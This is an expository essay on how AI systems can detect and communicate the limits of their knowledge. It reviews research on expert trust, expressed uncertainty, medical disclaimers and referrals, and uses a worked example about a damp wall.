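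A system could also classify each request before answering it, perhaps with the four questions about kind of knowledge, traces in text, checking and what the user must notice. It would lower its confidence, or ask for more information, whenever a good answer seemed to need bodily or collective knowledge. But these categories predict failure imperfectly. A system using them would have flagged questions about everyday American manners, which GPT-4.5 judged well, and passed questions about voting deadlines, which chatbots often got wrong. Two classifiers might also disagree. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60 per cent of the time. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. A classifier would therefore need to be corrected against real outcomes, which requires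 marked answers, and these are in short supply.

Another option is to measure the articulability gap, the part of a community's predictable choices that stated criteria miss. Spangher and colleagues recommend measuring it where possible and relying on written instructions where it is small. Where models can't learn the unstated part, they recommend considering whether to leave decisions to people. A developer could learn from the measurement, for example, that a model working from a list of criteria will misjudge short stories.

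Measuring the gap has serious limits as a warning system for individual requests. It requires a large record of past choices, which a small town's planning committee doesn't have. It rates a whole type of task, so it can't identify the rare story that the criteria misjudge, and Spangher and colleagues measured it only for text. A small gap also doesn't guarantee safety. On a mathematics forum, the gap was smaller for predicting which answer the questioner would accept than for predicting votes, yet relying on stated criteria caused a loss of about 7 percentage points for accepted answers and only about 1 for votes. Small differences matter more when the candidates are close. The gap also excludes anything the trained model failed to learn, which may be the knowledge a user most needs a warning about.

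Made-up terms can get around the shortage of marked answers, at least for rare facts. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist, so any confident description is wrong and no specialist has to mark the replies. It found that a model's behaviour on these concepts reliably indicates its behaviour on rare real ones. But a model can pass every test with invented procedures and still be overconfident about a real one such as cannulation, which is a common word with a large literature.

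As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of whether models can detect that a question is beyond them because of the kind of knowledge it needs. The 2025 laboratory trial with 153 beginners would be a good place to start, since researchers have already gone through the participants' conversations and identified incorrect advice. They could put the same questions to a current model, ask it how likely each piece of advice is to be correct, and have specialists test the advice at the bench. They could then compare confidence with accuracy separately for choosing DNA pieces, which uses explicit knowledge, and for handling cells, which depends partly on touch and sight. If the model were equally overconfident on both, sorting requests by Collins's categories would add little to an ordinary confidence score. If it were much more overconfident about handling cells, developers would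 have a reason to try sorting requests this way.

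## How should a system tell users where its knowledge ends?

A system may correctly work out that it can't tell whether a damp wall needs a builder, but the homeowner who asked still has to learn this from the answer and act on it. People usually judge advisers by how well they speak, what qualifications they hold and how their earlier advice turned out. A language model writes as fluently about a wall it has never seen as about the capital of France, so the homeowner can't use its fluency to tell which answers are reliable.

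### Choosing whom to believe

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two disagreeing experts without becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and the experts' track records.

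A novice usually can't check an expert's premises. Goldman thinks a novice may still learn something from a debate in which one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. He gives much less weight to quick, smooth replies, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can produce them without knowing more. A model's replies are quick and smooth, and a user who objects to one will usually get another fluent paragraph.

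Agreement among sources can also mislead users. In one of Goldman's examples, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. A homeowner who asks three chatbots the same question may have a similar problem, because the chatbots probably learned from much the same text and may share its errors, as models shared errors about everyday norms.

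A track record is still useful if it covers questions similar to the user's. Fifty correct answers about geography are little evidence that a model will be right about damp in a house. High exam scores have the same weakness as credentials, because they only measure how a model handles exam questions. Interests are worth checking, but a homeowner can more easily see why a damp-proofing firm might recommend damp-proofing than why a chatbot gives one answer rather than another.

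The most useful cue, drawn from another of Goldman's examples, is whether the speaker had any opportunity to observe what they describe. You sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic. You have some reason to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. You don't need to know anything about cars to lose confidence at that point. A homeowner can likewise ask what a model would have had to see, touch or hear to know what it claims.

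In their 2007 book, Collins and Evans divide meta-expertise, the ability to judge experts, into several kinds. Nearly everyone has ubiquitous discrimination, the everyday skill of sensing whether someone is sincere or has something to gain. Local discrimination draws on knowledge of particular people, as when neighbours know which builder never finishes a job. Technical connoisseurs can judge work they can't do themselves, and a homeowner who has employed many builders may become one. Specialists use downward discrimination to judge people who know less.

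Users can't judge a model well by signs of unease, such as hesitating or blushing, or by local reputation, because it has neither. Connoisseurs and specialists can still judge its advice, because they examine the advice itself, but they need that advice least. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further and proposes giving up the search for a way for novices to choose between experts. If novices have no good way to choose, a system has even more reason to state its own limits.

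### What users infer from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Each of 301 people in the United States saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions were multiple-choice for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and short trivia questions for a version of GPT-4o.

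The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, so most of what the models could detect about their own errors didn't reach the reader. People also thought the models were right more often than they were. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. People might overestimate them less in ordinary use, but this choice doesn't account for how little the explanations conveyed about which answers to doubt.

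In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the model sounded and how much it wrote. Long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, made people more confident than short ones of 24 to 34 words, but didn't help them spot errors. Readers of the long explanations scored 0.54, and readers of a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]" scored 0.57, a difference that could easily be chance.

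References can have a similar effect. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes earlier findings that users tend to trust answers with references even when the references are invented or irrelevant. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites one experiment in which citations raised trust even though they only weakly supported the answer, and another suggesting that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers. The difference probably depends on whether users open the sources.

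People judged the accuracy of answers better, and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, when the wording matched the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by selecting existing ratings of answers that happened to be worded tentatively when the model's confidence was low and firmly when it was high, so no participant had used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence. The matched wording also didn't make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace it, and when they overruled the model they were right only 33 per cent of the time.

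### "I'm not sure, but"

A warning may be more useful when people can check other sources. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. Some people saw half of its answers begin with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", while others saw an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" instead.

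| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers with no expression of doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people were less likely to agree with it and answered more accurately. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. People without the AI did best, but this is weak evidence about AI search in general, because the researchers had made this AI wrong half the time. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, people who had it answered correctly 33.0 per cent of the time, compared with 64.7 per cent for people without it.

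The researchers had placed the doubt at random, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. It helped because people had been agreeing too readily with an unreliable system. With a better system, the same random doubt could do harm. In the group that saw first-person doubt, people did 8.4 percentage points better when a wrong answer expressed doubt, and 3.0 points worse when a right answer did. If those figures held elsewhere, random doubt would do more harm than good once a system was right more than about 74 per cent of the time, since 3.0 × 0.74 is roughly 8.4 × 0.26. The figures come from a small exploratory analysis, so the threshold is only a rough guide, but it shows why a system that is usually right has to express doubt selectively, on the answers most likely to be wrong.

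First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system again. Their willingness averaged 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no doubt and 3.36 for people who saw impersonal doubt. A company that wants people to come back therefore has a reason to choose impersonal wording, even though it works less well.

More detailed warnings are not necessarily better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment that compared marking uncertain words, marking uncertain relations between statements, and giving one uncertainty level for the whole answer. Marking words made people agree with the AI more overall. Marking relations led them to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the AI's account of its uncertainty instead of checking.

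### Advice that people follow anyway

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examined what people do about their own problems, which medical quiz questions don't show. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the company Limbic AI had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. The researchers told everyone that the advice came from a language model and that they should treat it with caution.

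Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the people who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of those who had discussed a hobby. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62 per cent had followed it. People followed the advice slightly more often if the model had access to their personal details (77.7 per cent against 73.6). Those who had discussed a problem gained no more lasting well-being than those who had discussed a hobby.

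Everyone got the same warning, so the trial can't show how many more people would have followed the advice without it. The figures are also self-reported. Following the advice usually wasn't reckless, because the researchers judged only 0.09 per cent of the model's messages potentially harmful and filtered those out. But most people were still willing to act on the advice after a general caution at the start.

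Many people will also get AI advice through a human adviser. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a university timetable with a simulated adviser. Some advisers missed an invalid course choice. In some versions the adviser then asked an AI to check the plan, in others the AI monitored the conversation and flagged the error itself, and the rest had no AI. Everyone ended up with a valid timetable.

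People trusted advisers less after an error and were less willing to consult them again. They didn't trust the AI significantly more for catching the error, and its presence didn't significantly reduce the loss of trust in the adviser. A timetable matters less than a diagnosis, so patients might react differently to a doctor's error. If they react the same way, professionals will lose some trust when they let clients see an AI correct them, and some may prefer to hide the corrections.

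### What chatbots include now

The most familiar warning is the medical disclaimer. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 medical questions, three times each. They counted a disclaimer only if the model said it was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent for models from 2022 to 0.97 per cent for models from 2025.

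The starting figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included a disclaimer in 80.7 per cent of its answers on mental health but only 0.3 per cent of those on medication safety. The fall was also uneven, since Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, still included one in 57.2 per cent of its answers. For medical images, the researchers report a fall from 19.6 to 1.05 per cent, but the 1.05 per cent doesn't match their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers with 26 to 69 per cent of its answers, depending on the type of image, which would put the 2025 average at about 10 per cent.

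Models had largely stopped writing "I am not a doctor", but they were still telling people to see one. Sharma and colleagues didn't count that advice. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did, in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*. They sent 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025, and 97 per cent of the 908 answers indicated that the patient should consult a professional, at least if the symptoms continued or got worse. One of the four models was Grok 3, which had included no disclaimers in the earlier test.

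Later and narrower tests give a mixed picture:

- In a test on low back pain, *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, 82.8 per cent of answers to written questions included a health disclaimer, and ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet always included one. When the questions involved images, the overall figure fell to 28 per cent, and several leading models included none.
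- Five chatbots answered 250 questions about subjects such as cancer, vaccines and nutrition in February 2025. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that half the answers were inaccurate or incomplete. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the chatbots answered confidently with few caveats, and refused only twice.
- Google has said that the AI summaries above its search results tell people when it is important to seek expert advice. Gregory, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, reports that the company plays down these warnings.

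Researchers define disclaimers differently and ask different questions, so we can't tell from these results whether warnings are still becoming rarer. It matters more whether warnings appear on the answers that could cause harm. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested this with ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with a disclaimer was almost unrelated to the share that could have caused harm, so patients could hardly have used the disclaimers to judge danger.

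### Five ways to answer about a damp wall

A homeowner asks whether a damp patch on the spare room wall needs a builder. The cause might be condensation, which better heating and ventilation can often cure, or water leaking in from outside. A system could signal the limits of its knowledge in five ways.

| Signal | What the system could write |
|---|---|
| General disclaimer | I'm an AI and can make mistakes. Please check important information. |
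| Confidence figure | I'm 80 per cent confident that this is condensation, which doesn't need a builder. |
| Statement of what is missing | Your description fits both condensation and a leak. I can't tell which it is without knowing where the water comes from. |
| Request for an observation | Does the patch get wetter in the day or two after heavy rain, or on cold mornings when the windows steam up? |
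| Referral to a named kind of practitioner | Before you pay a builder, ask a building surveyor who doesn't sell damp treatments to find the source. If the damp has reached a socket, call an electrician first. |

The general disclaimer has the weakest support. It would be equally true of an answer about the capital of France, so the homeowner can't learn from it that this answer is riskier. Reis and colleagues cite research suggesting that disclaimers alone may hardly change what people think or do, but also a study in which people who heard one were more likely to contact a health professional. A disclaimer may prompt some people to get help, but the trial of personal advice suggests that many will go ahead anyway.

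A confidence figure has the advantage that it can vary from answer to answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which showing people a system's numerical confidence improved their performance, but they also note that people, including experts, often misread such numbers. Steyvers and colleagues' results support matching a system's words to its confidence, but only if the system is well calibrated, which is hard to check for advice about damp walls.

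Users need to weigh even an accurate confidence figure against the money at stake. Suppose a survey costs £200, and leaving a leak until spring would add £2,000 to the repair bill. The survey is worth paying for if the chance of a leak is above 10 per cent (200/2,000). If a system is 80 per cent confident that the problem is condensation, and the only alternative is a leak, the chance of a leak is 20 per cent. The homeowner should therefore book the survey, although "80 per cent confident" sounds like a reason not to.

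Asking for an observation could change that decision at no cost. Suppose that 80 per cent of leaking walls get wetter after rain, but only 10 per cent of walls with condensation do. If the homeowner has seen no change after rain, the chance of a leak becomes

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.76 ≈ 5%

which is below the threshold, so the homeowner can try opening the windows first. If the patch does get wetter, the chance rises to 0.16/0.24, or about 67 per cent. All these numbers are invented, but a real question could have the same effect if its answer separates the likely causes well.

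This signal also has the best evidence of improving the advice itself. Breda and colleagues found that Google's symptom checker was more accurate when it interviewed users. Models already ask some questions unprompted. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of children's hip X-rays, found that Gemini 1.5 Pro asked for more information in 98 per cent of its answers, and Claude and GPT-4o in about 61 per cent. A homeowner can tell the model what it can't see, but only if an untrained person would notice it. A surveyor can press the plaster and judge how far the damp has gone, and a homeowner can't gain that skill from a written question.

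The evidence for telling users what information a system lacks is mainly indirect. Kim, Liao and colleagues asked people why they thought the AI had expressed doubt. Of the 186 who had seen it do so, 102 thought it had been unable to answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem human, and people who believe that have little reason to check the answer. If the system says what information it lacks, users don't have to guess why it is unsure, and they know what to find out. But the system has to identify the missing information correctly, and earlier tests found that models have difficulty identifying why they are uncertain.

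When a system refers a homeowner to a named practitioner, the homeowner can check that person's credentials, interests and past work, and so has more of Goldman's evidence to go on. Specifying a surveyor who doesn't sell damp treatments addresses the most obvious bias. Most people followed GPT-4o's personal advice, so they might well follow a referral too, though the trial didn't test this separately. Nobody seems to have tested whether people are more likely to act on "ask a building surveyor" than on "consult a professional".

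For the damp wall, a sensible system would say what information is missing, ask about the rain, and then refer the homeowner to a professional if the answer leaves a serious chance of a leak. If there is a socket near the damp patch, the system should address the electrical danger before asking about the rain.

### When warnings and referrals cost too much

A warning that appears everywhere soon stops being informative. A system can give fewer, better-placed warnings only if its confidence is reliable for the kind of question being asked. Until a developer has measured that reliability for practical advice, the safest rough guide may be to warn users when the answer depends on something the system hasn't observed.

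Referral has a drawback even when people follow it, because some of them don't need to see a professional right away. Reis and colleagues had a doctor and a psychologist rate the urgency of 227 patient questions. They judged 77 to be of low urgency, meaning that online advice would be enough at first. The four models gave 308 answers to those 77 questions. Across all levels of urgency, only 135 answers did not clearly tell the patient to see a professional, and four of those were to urgent questions. Even if the other 131 were all answers to low-urgency questions, the models still sent the patient to a professional in at least 177 of the 308 cases, or 57 per cent. The true share could differ, because GPT-4o classified the answers and agreed only moderately with doctors for some models.

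In return, only those four of the 160 answers to urgent questions lacked a plain referral. A developer might accept many unnecessary appointments to avoid one missed emergency, but the patients and clinics that spend time and money on them may not. The models did recommend immediate help far more often in urgent cases.

Chatbots can also refer patients too rarely. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* collected 40 answers about straightening teeth from each of four chatbots. Failing to refer a patient who needed an examination contributed to safety concerns in 2 of ChatGPT's answers and 5 of Claude's, but 16 of Copilot's and 15 of Gemini's. The need for an examination is easy to miss in orthodontics because nothing feels urgent, but the dentist still has to look in the mouth. This is a reason to base referral on what the system can't observe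 as well as on how alarming the symptoms sound.

Some people have no expert to go to. Reis and colleagues cite a survey which found that people without regular access to primary care are particularly likely to ask chatbots for medical advice. Telling people to see their doctor doesn't help if they don't have one, and a homeowner who can't spare £200 won't hire a surveyor. If a system refuses to answer these people, they may get no advice, or worse advice from somewhere else.

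Even when a system can't fully answer a question, it can explain what is safe to try, which changes would make the problem urgent, and what cheaper help exists, such as a pharmacist or a council's housing team. A conditional referral does part of this by telling the person to seek help if the symptoms persist or get worse. DeepSeek-V3 gave conditional referrals as its strongest advice in 19 per cent of its answers, nearly twice as often as any other model in the study. The researchers didn't check whether the advice was correct, so a higher share isn't necessarily better. A conditional referral also relies on patients noticing when their symptoms get worse, and they may not know what to look for.

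### Judgements to leave with people

For some requests, the system should help a person decide without making the decision. Spangher and colleagues suggest this where much of a community's judgement goes unstated. They found that a model of people's preferences lost more of the unstated judgement as they gave more weight to stated criteria, while the reverse didn't happen. A journal that let a model score papers against a checklist might therefore get papers that satisfy the checklist but lack some of the qualities its editors used to recognise without one.

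This argument doesn't prove that people judge better, and the model that Gong and colleagues trained on journals' past decisions beat the experts. A person isn't automatically the better choice for predicting what a community will accept.

But people sometimes want a decision rather than a prediction. Councillors who vote on a planning application decide whether somebody may build, and voters can remove them for it. A model that forecast every vote correctly would still have no authority to cast one. The timetable experiment suggests that people still hold the human adviser responsible even when an AI visibly shapes the result, so the adviser needs enough time and knowledge to reject the AI's proposals. A system could still save a councillor hours by finding the relevant policies and similar past cases, provided it made clear that it hadn't visited the site or heard from the neighbours.
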